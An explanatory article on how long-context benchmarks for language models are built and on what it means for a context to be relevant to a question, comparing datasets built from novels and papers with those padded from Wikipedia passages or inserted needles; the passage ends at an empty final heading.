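# Realistic and synthetic long-context benchmarks, and what they test about context relevance

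## What makes a long context relevant to a question?

In a long-context benchmark, a language model receives a long text together with each question, and a grader, usually a program, compares the model's answer with a reference answer. The texts are broadly either realistic or synthetic. Realistic contexts are works that people wrote as wholes for human readers, such as novels and research papers. Researchers assemble synthetic contexts for the test, either by joining short passages, very often from Wikipedia, or by inserting facts into other text. They usually add extra material to reach a target length.

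How well a score on a realistic or synthetic benchmark measures a model's handling of long documents depends on context relevance, meaning how much the text given with a question bears on answering it. A novel is obviously relevant to a question about its heroine. The connection is much less obvious when the text is fifty encyclopedia entries and only two of them answer the question, even though the model needs those two.

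### The parts of a test item

Language models process text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the most text a model can work with at one time, including its own response. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, compares it to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text used in training.

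A typical question in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is about the debt-to-GDP ratio of the country where Anthony Ukpo once served in government. The reference answer is 11 percent. To answer correctly, a model has to find one sentence about Ukpo's posts as a minister and governor in Nigeria and another that gives Nigeria's ratio. This is a multi-hop question, meaning that its answer combines facts from two or more passages.

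The passages that a dataset marks as containing the evidence are its gold passages. Around them, in a synthetic context, lies text of two sorts. A distractor is an added passage close in topic to the question that does not answer it; an article on Ghana's public debt would serve here. Filler has nothing to do with the question and is there for length, so a cake recipe would do. (Some papers call filler a "random distractor", which invites confusion.)

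In another common design, the builders write the evidence themselves. They insert a fact, the needle, into a long text, the haystack, and ask the model for it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists needles that include strings of digits, single sentences, whole passages and computer functions. The haystack may be one noisy sentence repeated many times, essays or a code repository.

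The main alternative to giving a model a whole text collection is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search system selects the parts that look most relevant to the question, and the model reads only those.

### Realistic and synthetic texts

In comparing RAG with full input, Li and colleagues reviewed nine earlier studies that had compared or combined the two, and found that few clearly defined "long context". They therefore considered the two words separately, and used a dictionary definition of "context" as "the situation within which something happens, and that can help explain it". They argue that, on this definition, a question's context should help explain the question and so be strongly relevant to it. Builders of long-context datasets have not always followed this principle.

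The dictionary definition of "context" is weak support for the argument, because engineers use the word for any text in the window. Anthropic, for example, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it responds. An unrelated cake recipe counts as context in that sense, though it doesn't meet the dictionary definition. The argument is stronger as a requirement for test design. If a score is supposed to predict how a model will treat documents that somebody had a reason to consult, the test should use documents of that kind.

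On this basis, Li and colleagues distinguish realistic from synthetic texts. Realistic texts, such as the novels in the NovelQA dataset, require reading comprehension, because the model has to absorb dense information spread across a cohesive work and reason over it. Li and colleagues consider these texts highly relevant because the questions normally come from the document itself. Synthetic texts, such as the Wikipedia-based sets in the LongBench benchmark, require the model to find and check facts. Their construction already resembles a RAG pipeline, since someone selected passages related to the question before the model saw them.

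Synthetic texts let a benchmark's builder choose the length and where the evidence sits. The builder can therefore measure position effects such as "lost in the middle", the tendency of models to miss evidence far from either end of the input. But each irrelevant passage added for length makes the whole text less relevant, and Li and colleagues doubt that robustness to such noise represents real use. Six of the nine studies still used synthetic contexts, as did Li and colleagues, who ask that benchmarks containing both synthetic and realistic contexts report results for each separately.

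They present the link between text type and ability as an observation and run no experiment to isolate it. They also concede, too briefly, that both kinds of text are only proxies for context relevance to some extent, because the scope of the context (how much of it is necessary for the answer) depends on the question and is hard to define.

Liu and colleagues use a different definition, calling a benchmark synthetic if its makers constructed it entirely by rule, and "real-world" if it consists mainly of practical tasks with human annotation. By this definition LongBench is real-world, although Li and colleagues use its Wikipedia sets as their example of synthetic text. The two papers don't disagree about any fact, but Liu and colleagues classify benchmarks by task, while Li and colleagues classify them by text, which is what matters for relevance.

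### On topic, sufficient, needed

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Sufficient Context* that "relevant" can mean anything in RAG research from containing the answer to sharing a topic with the question. They add that even gold passages vary in how much they contribute to the answer.

An invented item separates three meanings. The question: who designed the library in the native town of the painter Ines Varga?

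| Text given to the model | On topic? | Sufficient? | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Ines Varga is a native of Tolmere." | Yes | No | Yes |
| B. "Paul Henning designed the Tolmere library, which opened in 1908." | Hard to tell without A | No | Yes |
| C. "Ines Varga spent much of her childhood in the library of her native town, and later painted the building eleven times." | Yes | No | No |
| D. "Beat the eggs and sugar until pale." | No | No | No |
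| A and B together | Yes | Yes | Yes, both |
| A, B, C and D together | In part | Yes | Only A and B |

Passage C is a good distractor because it is on topic but neither sufficient nor needed to answer the question. It concerns the right painter, town and building, and a search system that matches words would probably rank it above B. Yet a reader who has only C cannot answer the question, and one who already has A and B does not need it.

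Being on topic is the weakest of the three properties. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), a paper on using language models to grade search results, treats it as one criterion among several and has the grader check whether a passage is about the same subject as the whole query, not just a single word of it. C passes that check easily.

Sufficiency is a property of the question and the whole context together. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if the information in it makes some answer plausible. A plausible answer must at least be of the right type, so a question about a birthplace calls for a place. The answer need not be true, so A and B would still be sufficient if passage B named the wrong architect. However, the connections have to be in the text. In one of their examples, a text that gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother is not sufficient to answer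 where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also identifies the mother as Alice and states that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Adding text to a context can make it sufficient or insufficient to answer a question. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali's train from Paris to Marseille would. Joren and colleagues also count contradictory information as insufficient, so a passage crediting the Tolmere library to another architect would make the context insufficient even if it still contained A and B. Padding a context with related passages risks introducing such a contradiction.

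Judges do not always agree on sufficiency either. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a method for judging it. The method did well on MuSiQue, a dataset with longer chains of reasoning, and on several sets of open-ended questions, but it did much worse than a simpler automatic grader on SQuAD v2 and FaithEval. The paper attributes the failure to the definition of sufficiency, which it calls subjective.

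"Needed" is the strictest of the three, and information retrieval has an old logical version of it. In one textbook's terminology, a set of stored sentences is a *minimal premiss set* if the answer follows from it but would no longer follow if any one sentence were removed. A sentence is logically relevant if it belongs to such a set. This definition handles a case that a plain deletion test gets wrong. If a second passage repeats that Varga comes from Tolmere, the answer still follows when either copy is deleted. Deleting them one at a time would therefore show neither to be needed, although the answer depends on having one of them. Such repetition is common in long books.

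Passage B looks irrelevant without A, because it only states a fact about a building in a town that the question never mentions. *Realize What Matters* (2026) makes the general point that relevance is not intrinsic to a passage, since text that looks irrelevant alone may be crucial beside other text. The paper's method therefore goes back over each document in several rounds and revises its notes on what is relevant as it gathers more information about the collection. A benchmark builder who labels passages one by one, by their similarity to the question, would be likely to label B as filler.

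Li and colleagues' claim about realistic texts seems partly right once the three meanings are separated. A novel is on topic for a question somebody wrote about it and normally contains enough to answer it, but the answer may not require much of the novel. For the question of where Valancourt, a character in Ann Radcliffe's *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, lost his wealth, Li and colleagues list only one relevant sentence, which gives the answer as Paris. They list two for the question about Ukpo and Nigeria's debt. Two questions are too few to support conclusions about the datasets they came from, but they show that a question about a story doesn't always require more of the text than one that links encyclopedia facts.

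### One document or several

Li and colleagues warn against equating "single-document" and "multi-document", the categories many benchmarks use to sort their tasks, with realistic and synthetic. A file made by pasting together forty fragments counts as a single document but is still synthetic. A context can also have many sources that all matter, as in their example of a group of research papers on the same problem. A question about how the papers' findings differ could need every one of them, and nobody would have added any of them for length.

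Such a group of papers also doesn't fit neatly into either the realistic or the synthetic category. No author wrote the collection as a whole, so it is not realistic in the strict sense, but each paper in it is, and a scientist might well give a model exactly that set. Liu and colleagues call one benchmark, Loong, "semi-realistic", a useful label for contexts between the two categories. How the documents came to be together has more to do with relevance than how many there are, which benchmarks presumably report because it is easy to count.

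### How long is "long"?

The word "long" has no fixed meaning. Of the nine studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, only two stated a threshold. ChatQA2 set it at more than 32,000 tokens and LongBench v2 at more than 8,000. Li and colleagues inferred thresholds for the other seven from the models and datasets those studies used. Three seemed to start at 8,000 tokens, three at 16,000, and one, OP-RAG, at 128,000. Even 4,000 tokens, which is below all nine thresholds, far exceeds the 512-token limit of BERT-base, an earlier language model.

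Li and colleagues' own material is shorter than the label suggests. In at least five of the 12 question sets they used, the average context was under 8,000 tokens before they added any passages, even if the lengths they list are word counts. The shortest set, from English-language exams, has a listed average of 729. Four of the five are single-document sets without Wikipedia padding, which fits the team's remark that realistic text is dense but scarce.

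Context windows have grown much faster than the texts used to test them. Liu and colleagues trace the growth from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to a million and in one case ten million. By late 2026, a million tokens was ordinary among leading models. Anthropic lists that size for Claude Fable 5.2 and more than a dozen other models. OpenAI's specification page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, including up to 922,000 for input. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 with a million, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). A text of 8,000 tokens fills less than one percent of such a window.

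Token counts from different models are not strictly comparable, because model families split text differently. Anthropic puts a million tokens at about 750,000 words for its older models and about 555,000 for those since Claude Opus 4.7. A novel on Tolstoy's scale, which Liu and colleagues put at 560,000 words, would fit in a million-token window on the older models but slightly exceed it on the newer ones. A product may also offer less than the advertised window. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reports subscribers' complaints that Gemini chats fell well short of the million tokens, or 1,500 pages, in Google's promotional material.

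Li and colleagues want every study to state whether "long" refers to the model's capacity or to the text in the dataset. A larger capacity does not make the text more relevant, and it leaves room for much more unneeded text. Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, and that what goes into the window therefore matters as much as its size.

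## How are benchmarks built from novels and research papers?

A realistic benchmark starts with a finished text and needs people to write questions about it, and having them read the whole text is the expensive part. For some datasets, the question writers worked from a one-page summary. For others, they worked from an abstract or had read the whole work. What the writers read largely determines how much of the text is needed to answer a question, and sometimes whether the text answers it at all.

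### Writing from a summary

For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) collected 1,567 stories. About half were books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and the rest were film scripts from the web. They matched each story with its Wikipedia plot summary and hired crowdworkers to write ten questions and answers each, using only the summary. They asked the workers to imagine testing students who had read the story but not the summary. This produced about 30 questions per story, 46,765 in all.

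Writing questions from summaries saved a great deal of reading, since an average summary runs to about 650 tokens and an average story to about 61,000. Kočiský and colleagues also used summaries because people who write questions with a passage in front of them tend to ask about that passage, often about one sentence of it. People who have only a summary ask about the plot, and they can't ask about minor scenes that the summary leaves out. In a sample of 300 questions, 31 percent had a person as the answer, 25 percent a description and 9 percent a reason.

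One question about the script of the film *Jacob's Ladder* is what fatal injury Jacob sustains, and the reference answer is a bayonet wound to the gut. The evidence is in two passages. In an early scene, an attacker drives eight inches of blade into Jacob's stomach. At the end, a doctor in a field hospital takes off his mask and says "He's gone", and a nurse pulls a sheet over Jacob's head. The two passages total about 100 words, roughly 0.2 percent of a story of average length. Film scripts tend to be shorter than books, so the true share may be two or three times that, but it would still be under one percent.

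Even this small amount of evidence may still be hard to find. The words "fatal", "injury" and "death" appear in neither extract. A search system that matches words could use only Jacob's name, which presumably appears throughout the script. A reader also needs both scenes, because the first shows a wound and only the last shows that he died.

The method's weak point is that the question writers worked only from the summary. A second round of workers judged whether each question was answerable and accepted all but 2.3 percent, but they too had only the summary. Kočiský and colleagues examined a few stories by hand and found that most questions needed several paragraphs or more. They describe no check of the remaining questions against the stories. *TVShowGuess* (2022), a paper about identifying speakers in television scripts, argues that the questions demand little reasoning because the story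 states the evidence explicitly, though readers sometimes have to connect a broad event in the summary with the detailed scenes that make it up. The *Jacob's Ladder* item fits this description.

A NarrativeQA score also means little unless one knows which text the model read. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad test suite, uses the summaries instead of the full stories. The context then almost certainly contains the answer, because the question writers worked from the summaries, but at 650 tokens it is too short to test long-context performance.

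### Writing from an abstract

Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, wanted questions from people who did not already know the answers. Their dataset, QASPER, has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing. The 25 question writers worked or studied in that field. They chose papers that interested them, read only the title and abstract, and asked questions that the abstract did not answer but the paper probably would. A separate group of 51 people then read the full papers. For each question, they decided whether the paper answered it, wrote the answer, and marked the smallest set of paragraphs, figures or tables that supported it.

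These marks come close to the strict sense of "needed" in the previous section. If several paragraphs could each answer the question, the annotators chose the one that answered it best, or the earliest if several were equally good. The gold evidence therefore leaves out repetitions of the answer elsewhere in the paper.

The question writers sometimes guessed wrong about what a paper contained, and for 10.2 percent of the questions, the paper is on topic but doesn't contain the answer. In a sample of 200 questions, about a third could be asked of most papers in the field, such as which datasets the paper used, while the rest made sense only for the paper they were written about.

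One item concerns a neural network that shares a component, the Meta-LSTM, among many language tasks. The question is which new tasks the researchers use to show that the shared knowledge transfers. The gold evidence is one 57-word paragraph, which explains that they train on 15 tasks, transfer the component to the remaining task without changing its parameters, and rotate which task is left out. If the paper is 5,000 words long, an ordinary length for a conference paper, this is a little over one percent of the text. The paragraph doesn't name any of the tasks, so even gold evidence may not contain everything a question calls for.

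Many QASPER questions require evidence from more than one part of a paper. One question, about how a paper's baselines select documents, requires paragraphs from three sections. Dasigi and colleagues report that 55.5 percent of answers with purely textual evidence cite several paragraphs. A recount in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) puts the share at 43 percent of questions, with an average of 2.1 evidence passages each. The figures probably differ because the recount counted questions rather than answers and excluded questions that were unanswerable, lacked evidence or had purely numeric answers.

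The rest of the paper mostly hindered the models of the time. On answers copied directly from the text, a small model scored 31 out of 100 when given the full paper and 54 when given only the gold evidence.

### Writing from the whole text

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) objected to the summary method, noting that more than 60 percent of NarrativeQA's questions ask "what" or "who" and that its sources are famous enough that they are discussed at length in language models' training data. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read each text in full before writing questions about it. The texts are mainly science-fiction stories and magazine articles, and they average about 5,000 tokens, which is short enough to read in one sitting.

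A question writer who has the full text can easily ask about a single sentence, so Pang and colleagues added a timed check. An annotator reads the question and its four possible answers, then has 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. The text then disappears, and the annotator has five seconds to choose an answer. Five people do this for each question, and others answer it with no time limit. If most of the timed annotators get it wrong and the untimed ones agree on an answer, the question counts as hard and its writer earns a bonus. Half of the 6,737 questions in the final set are hard by this definition.

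The unhurried readers also rated how much of the text each question needed. They chose "at least a third" or more for 26 percent of hard questions and 22 percent of easy ones, a small difference for a check meant to select questions about the whole text. The check seems to select questions whose answers are hard to find rather than questions that need a lot of text, and the *Jacob's Ladder* item shows how different the two can be. About a fifth of the ratings for hard questions, and a quarter of those for easy ones, were "only a sentence or two". The raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, so these shares are rough.

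*L-Eval* (2023), which reused 202 QuALITY questions, found that extracting paragraphs was enough to solve most of the dataset. Pang and colleagues had argued the opposite because, even with excerpts selected by their similarity to the correct answer, the best model reached only 78 percent, 15 points below people. But models in 2021 read any text poorly, so the gap is weak evidence about the questions. *L-Eval* also added questions that require the whole document, such as which sentence is the longest and how many words the story contains, but a person could answer them without understanding the story.

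Paying people to read entire novels would cost far more, so Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) recruited mainly students of English literature for *NovelQA* and let them choose novels they already knew. The dataset has 2,305 questions on 89 novels, which average more than 200,000 tokens. For half of the questions, the annotators filled in templates with characters or objects from the book. The team had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 beforehand and designed the templates around what the models handled poorly, which was information spread over several chapters and details unrelated to the main theme. The annotators wrote the other half freely. Some 35 percent of all the questions are multi-hop, and 22 percent concern small details.

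*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai et al., 2024) criticizes NovelQA's multi-hop questions for involving simple tasks such as tallying, and cites one about how many times a character jumped off and ran. Such a question covers the whole book but requires little understanding of it.

The NoCha dataset consists of claims about novels instead of questions. Its 23 annotators had already read the books. Of the 67 books, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, which reduces the chance that they were in models' training data. For each pair, an annotator writes a true claim about an event or character and a false one that differs only on that point. In an example on NoCha's website, from the novel *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim begins "Despite her skills" and the false one "By using her skills". The model is given the book, judges each claim separately, and gets credit for a pair only if it judges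 both claims correctly. A model that labels every claim true would be right about half of the claims but score zero, and random guessing would score 25 percent.

Karpinska and colleagues had annotators judge how much text was necessary for 121 of NoCha's 1,001 pairs. One or two sentences were enough for 12 percent, a longer continuous passage was enough for 40 percent, and the remaining 48 percent required reasoning over the whole book. Writing from the full text therefore does not necessarily produce questions about single sentences. NoCha's annotators chose books they had already read for their own reasons, while QuALITY's writers were assigned texts, which may explain part of the contrast. The comparison is only rough, because the average NoCha book is also about 25 times as long as a QuALITY text.

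### Renaming the characters

A model may remember an older novel from its training. ∞Bench, another 2024 benchmark, tries to keep models from relying on memory in its novel tasks by replacing the names of main characters and other central entities. For example, a version of *Pride and Prejudice* might call Elizabeth Bennet "Anna Holt" and Mr. Darcy "Mr. Crane". Asked whom Anna Holt marries, a model that reads the text will answer "Mr. Crane", while one that relies on memory will either fail to recognize her or answer "Mr. Darcy", which the grader marks wrong.

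Changing the names in a novel keeps the text exactly as relevant to the question, which is this method's advantage over adding or removing passages. But the plot, setting and prose also stay the same. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered novels, it recognized the originals and identified the changed names. A model that can do this can also answer from memory and substitute the new names.

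### Newer sets of working documents

People mostly give language models reports and manuals rather than novels. For *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu et al., 2024), 97 annotators uploaded documents they had personally read or used. Its 503 multiple-choice questions cover papers, novels, financial reports, legal documents and user guides, as well as material that wasn't written as a single text, such as chat histories, code repositories and tables. Half of the contexts are longer than 54,000 words, and the longest has about two million.

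Annotators could not write questions that relied on simple retrieval or counting large numbers. Each question then went through two reviews. Three fast models tried it first, and if all three were right, the annotator had to make it harder. A human reviewer with a search tool tried it next, and if the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question also went back to the annotator. The models could read only 128,000 tokens, and the review system cut the middle out of anything longer. Some questions about very long documents may therefore have passed as difficult because the evidence had been cut.

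The reviewers, who could give up on a question after 15 minutes, answered 53.7 percent of the final questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. On academic questions that involved several documents, they scored only 22 percent, worse than guessing. The human baseline therefore reflects what an educated person can do in 15 minutes with a search tool, and a careful reader with several hours would presumably do much better. The best model on the official *LongBench v2* leaderboard is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 63.3 percent. The newest entries date from July 2025, so the leaderboard doesn't include the leading models of 2026.

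AA-LCR has more recent scores. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, released this set of 100 questions in August 2025. Each question comes with one of 30 document sets, which average 99,325 tokens. Company reports are the subject of 63 questions, and the rest cover material such as legal documents, government consultations and academic papers. Undergraduates wrote the questions with access to three weaker models, and had to make them hard enough for those models to fail. Every answer combines information from several documents. The document sets are semi-realistic, like the group of research papers in the previous section.

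Human testers typically got 40 to 60 percent right on the first attempt, although they largely agreed with the reference answers once they saw them. When the benchmark was released, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 69 percent. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, a later version, Moonshot's Kimi K3 leads with 88.7 percent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3. The test has only 100 questions, so the gap between those two is less than one question.

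### What realistic text costs

Building LongBench v2 took more than two months and 100,000 yuan, or about 200 yuan ($28) per question. QuALITY cost $9.10 per question, including those that the team discarded. NoCha and NovelQA cost less, at about $3.30 per pair and about $1.50 per question, presumably because their annotators had already read the books and weren't paid for that time. Access to commercial models for testing on NoCha cost about $8,000 more, over twice the cost of the dataset itself.

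Scoring is also a problem. NarrativeQA and QASPER score a model's answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer. One NarrativeQA question asks how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II*, and the reference answer is "her son". "Dana's baby boy" would be correct but share no words with it. People therefore get mediocre scores on these two datasets, and scores on them can't be compared with scores on the other datasets.

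| Dataset | Form of the answer | Human score | How people were tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Free text, scored by word overlap | 57 out of 100 | One worker's answer against another's, both from the summary |
| QASPER | Free text, copied text, yes/no or "unanswerable", scored by word overlap | 61 out of 100 | Annotators' answers against each other |
| QuALITY | One of four options | 93.5% | Majority of three readers, no time limit |
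| NovelQA | Free text, or one of four options | 90%, or 97% | People who had read the novel |
| NoCha | True or false, for two claims | 97% of single claims | A second reader of the same book |
| LongBench v2 | One of four options | 53.7% | 15 minutes with a search tool |
| AA-LCR | Free text | 40–60% | First attempt |

Multiple choice solves the scoring problem, but the answer options help the model. In 2024, GPT-4 answered 47 percent of NovelQA's questions correctly in its own words and 72 percent when it could choose from four options. A checklist is a more laborious alternative. For GDP.pdf, a Surge AI test on 100 professional documents, experts wrote 1,275 grading criteria, and a task counts only if the response meets all of that task's criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2 percent. That is far below the current AA-LCR scores, though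 the all-or-nothing grading must account for part of the difference.

Benchmark builders cannot change the length of a realistic text without damaging it. Pang and colleagues shortened about 40 percent of the Gutenberg texts in QuALITY to stay within 6,000 words, keeping only the opening of each, but the question writers saw the same shortened texts as the models. Wang and colleagues cut the ends of novels to fit each model's context window after the questions already existed, so a question about the last chapters came with a context that was on topic but no longer sufficient to answer it.

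Difficulty also changes with length because people ask different questions about long and short documents. In LongBench v2, the reviewers got 75 percent right when putting events from novels in order, with a median length of 96,000 words, but only 50 percent on single academic texts, with a median of 14,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 67 percent on the shortest group of contexts, 56 percent on the middle group and 71 percent on the longest. The mix of tasks differs between the groups, so these scores don't show that extra length helps the model. Bai and colleagues recommend comparing models within a length group, not comparing one model's scores across groups. The original *LongBench* (2023) included a version with a more even spread of lengths for the same reason, but the questions and texts still differ between lengths. To measure the effect of length alone, a builder has to ask the same question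 with more or less text around the evidence, which means adding text to the original document or removing some of it.

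## How are benchmarks built from Wikipedia passages and added noise?

Unlike a novel, a context made of separate Wikipedia passages can be lengthened by adding more passages. Many benchmarks of this kind take their questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three datasets designed to test reasoning across passages. Their makers were not trying to create long contexts, and the MuSiQue team discarded paragraphs of more than 300 words so that the contexts would fit the models of the time. Other researchers later lengthened the contexts.

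### The short datasets behind the questions

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi et al., 2018) builds most of its 112,779 questions from pairs of Wikipedia articles in which the first paragraph of one links to the other. The opening paragraphs of two such articles probably share something worth asking about. Crowdworkers read both paragraphs, wrote a question that required both, and marked the sentences that supported the answer. For about a quarter of the questions, the pairs came from lists of similar things, such as high mountains, and the workers wrote a question comparing the two.

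Each HotpotQA question has two gold paragraphs. In the version with distractors, a search system adds the eight Wikipedia paragraphs that best match the question. It ranks paragraphs by the word pairs they share with the question, giving more weight to rare pairs. This noise lowered a 2018 baseline model's score for word overlap with the reference answers from 64 out of 100 with only the gold paragraphs to 58 with all ten.

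A program wrote the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) combined Wikipedia with Wikidata, a database of simple statements about people and things. For example, Wikidata lists the 6th Earl of Exeter as the father of John Cecil, the 7th Earl, and the 5th Earl as the father of the 6th. The program applies the rule that a father's father is a paternal grandfather, then fills in a template to produce the question "Who was the 7th Earl's paternal grandfather?" It keeps a question only if the first article's summary mentions the linking person (here, the 6th Earl) but not the answer, and the second article's summary contains the answer.

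Most of the 192,606 questions have two gold paragraphs and eight distractors. Questions that compare two things through a link, such as which of two films had the director who was born first, have four gold paragraphs and six distractors. Ho and colleagues retrieved the 50 paragraphs most similar to each question, then chose distractors from these based on the types of entity in the gold paragraphs. A question about two earls, for example, presumably comes with distractors about other people.

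*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds its questions from existing ones that a single passage could answer. Two questions can be combined if the answer to the first is a named person or thing that appears in the second. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so that question can be combined with one about who succeeded Sam Nujoma. Trained models filtered out pairs in which the second question was answerable without the first, a shortcut common in multi-hop datasets. Crowdworkers then wrote the final wording, in this case "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The dataset has 24,814 questions, each with two to four steps.

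A MuSiQue context has 20 paragraphs, two to four of them gold. To find the distractors, Trivedi and colleagues searched with the component questions but removed the intermediate answers, so the search for the Namibia item would not include Nujoma's name. They searched only paragraphs that were gold for some single-step question. Every distractor therefore answers a different question from the one the model has to answer, so distractors are hard to recognize by style or source, and the same paragraph can be evidence in one item and noise in another.

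The team also made an unanswerable version of each question, with the same wording but a context that lacks the answer to one of the steps. This context is on topic but insufficient. One team member judged 50 items from the combined set by hand, and 45 of the judgments matched the labels.

### How LongBench lengthened the items

The first LongBench took 200 questions from each of the three datasets. *LongBench* describes the lengthening in terms that amount to four steps:

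1. Replace each paragraph, gold or distractor, with the complete Wikipedia passage that it came from.
2. Put the gold passages into the context.
3. Add distractor passages until the total reaches a maximum length.
4. Shuffle all the passages.

The resulting contexts average 9,151 words for HotpotQA, 4,887 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 11,214 for MuSiQue. The first step probably adds most of the length. Ten opening paragraphs of about 70 words each total only 700 words, while ten complete passages averaging about 900 words would fill a typical HotpotQA context. If so, much of the added text is the rest of articles already excerpted in the short version, including the gold articles. The contexts are therefore artificial collections of individually realistic articles.

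Shuffling the passages made truncation a problem for models with short windows. When an input was too long, LongBench cut out its middle, because the beginning and end might hold the instructions or the question. After shuffling, the evidence was as likely to be in the middle as anywhere else. A model with a 4,000-token window could read about 3,000 of the 9,151 words in an average HotpotQA context, so a short piece of evidence had roughly one chance in three of being kept, and two separate pieces had roughly one chance in nine of both being kept. Such a model probably received an insufficient context for most two-passage questions, so its score reflected the size of its window more than how it handled noise.

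Li and colleagues used LongBench's procedure on a larger scale. They started with 200 or 300 questions from each of the three datasets, collected about 2,000 more for each from the original sources, and added distracting passages to lengthen the contexts. These datasets and Natural Questions, which is also based on Wikipedia, supply 7,809 of the 19,188 questions (41 percent) in their full collection. They acknowledge that only a small portion of these contexts is useful.

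### How much of the context is gold?

An item from HotpotQA shows how small that portion is. The question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* came out, and the answer is Malfunkshun. One 59-word gold paragraph is about Malfunkshun's only album and mentions that the singer Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, had died in 1990. The other gold paragraph, at 76 words, is about Mother Love Bone and places Wood's death days before the planned release of *Apple*. Of the 135 words in the two paragraphs, 100 are in the five sentences that the crowdworker marked as support.

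Li and colleagues list an average context length of 10,602.7 for their HotpotQA sample but do not give the unit beside the figure. Their figures are probably in tokens, or in words with punctuation marks counted separately, judging by a comparison with LongBench. Both list 150 questions from MultiFieldQA, a set about reports, papers and similar documents, and Li and colleagues' average for it is 25 percent higher than LongBench's word count.

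| Assumed length of the context | Two gold paragraphs (135 words) | Marked sentences (100 words) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,603 words | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 10,603 tokens, or about 7,950 words | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 9,151 words (LongBench's average) | 1.5% | 1.1% |

These shares are calculated with the original short paragraphs. Gold passages take up much more of the context when they are complete articles: two of ten equally long articles would make up 20 percent of it. The evidence would still be the same 100 words or so, because the rest of the article on Mother Love Bone is no more necessary for this question than an article on another band. A builder could therefore report that 20 percent of a context is gold when only about one percent is needed.

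The needed text is also about one percent of the QASPER example from the previous section, and less than that in the *Jacob's Ladder* example. At least in these few cases, joined passages and realistic documents can be told apart by how the rest of the text relates to the evidence, but not by the proportion of text needed. The rest of the film script concerns the same man and events, and reading it helps someone understand the two key scenes. The rest of a HotpotQA context is mostly articles that a search system found because they shared words with the question.

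A two-passage question may also require little reasoning. In this item, the first paragraph alone nearly gives the answer, since it names both Malfunkshun and Wood's later band and mentions his death.

### Needles in essays

Other builders write the evidence themselves. Greg Kamradt's 2023 needle-in-a-haystack test popularized this design. He placed a sentence about San Francisco (the needle) in Paul Graham's essays (the haystack). The tester varies the length of the haystack and the needle's position in it.

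*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 13 tasks, with 500 examples per task at each of six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Its basic needle assigns a "special magic number" to a keyword. In some variants, the haystack is a few sentences about green grass and blue sky, repeated as needed. In harder ones, several needles give numbers for different keywords, and the model has to report the right one. The hardest of these fills the whole haystack with distractor needles.

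RULER's question-answering tasks are closer to LongBench. RULER takes a question from an existing short dataset, such as the Wikipedia-based SQuAD, and places its gold paragraphs among others drawn at random from the same dataset. Hsieh and colleagues call the added paragraphs distracting, but did not choose them for their similarity to the question. Most are filler, although a random draw will sometimes include one on the right topic.

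Other tasks require the entire context. In one, the model reads a long list of words and reports the ten most common. In a similar LongBench task, the model reads a shuffled set of Wikipedia paragraphs, some of them repeated, and counts how many different ones there are. Both tasks meet the strictest of the three senses of relevance in the first section, "needed", but neither requires the model to understand what the text is about. The counting task would work equally well with paragraphs in a language the model had never seen.

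### Books as filler

*BABILong* (2024) scatters short facts through long text from books and asks questions that require the model to combine them. Its 20 types of task include chaining facts, counting and simple deduction. Its ready-made contexts are up to ten million tokens long.

Suppose a benchmark builder inserts "Clara picked up the lamp" into chapter 3 of *The Mysteries of Udolpho* and "Clara went to the cellar" into chapter 20, then asks where the lamp is. Answering requires only those two sentences, so replacing the novel with tax regulations would not change the answer. The novel would be a realistic context for a question about its own plot, such as where Valancourt lost his wealth.

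Whether a test text is realistic or synthetic therefore depends on more than who wrote it. Even a work written as a whole for human readers becomes filler if the question has nothing to do with it. Nearly every sentence in BABILong's contexts comes from a real book, so a definition based only on the source of the text would wrongly classify the benchmark as realistic. A buyer or developer might then take a good BABILong score as a sign that a model understands novels.

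The books make the test harder than repeated sentences about grass and sky would, because characters in fiction often pick things up and go to places, so some sentences resemble the inserted facts. *BABILong* reports that popular models of 2024 effectively used only 10 to 20 percent of the context, and that their scores fell sharply as the reasoning became more complex. These figures are too old to describe current models.

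### Confusing facts and changed names

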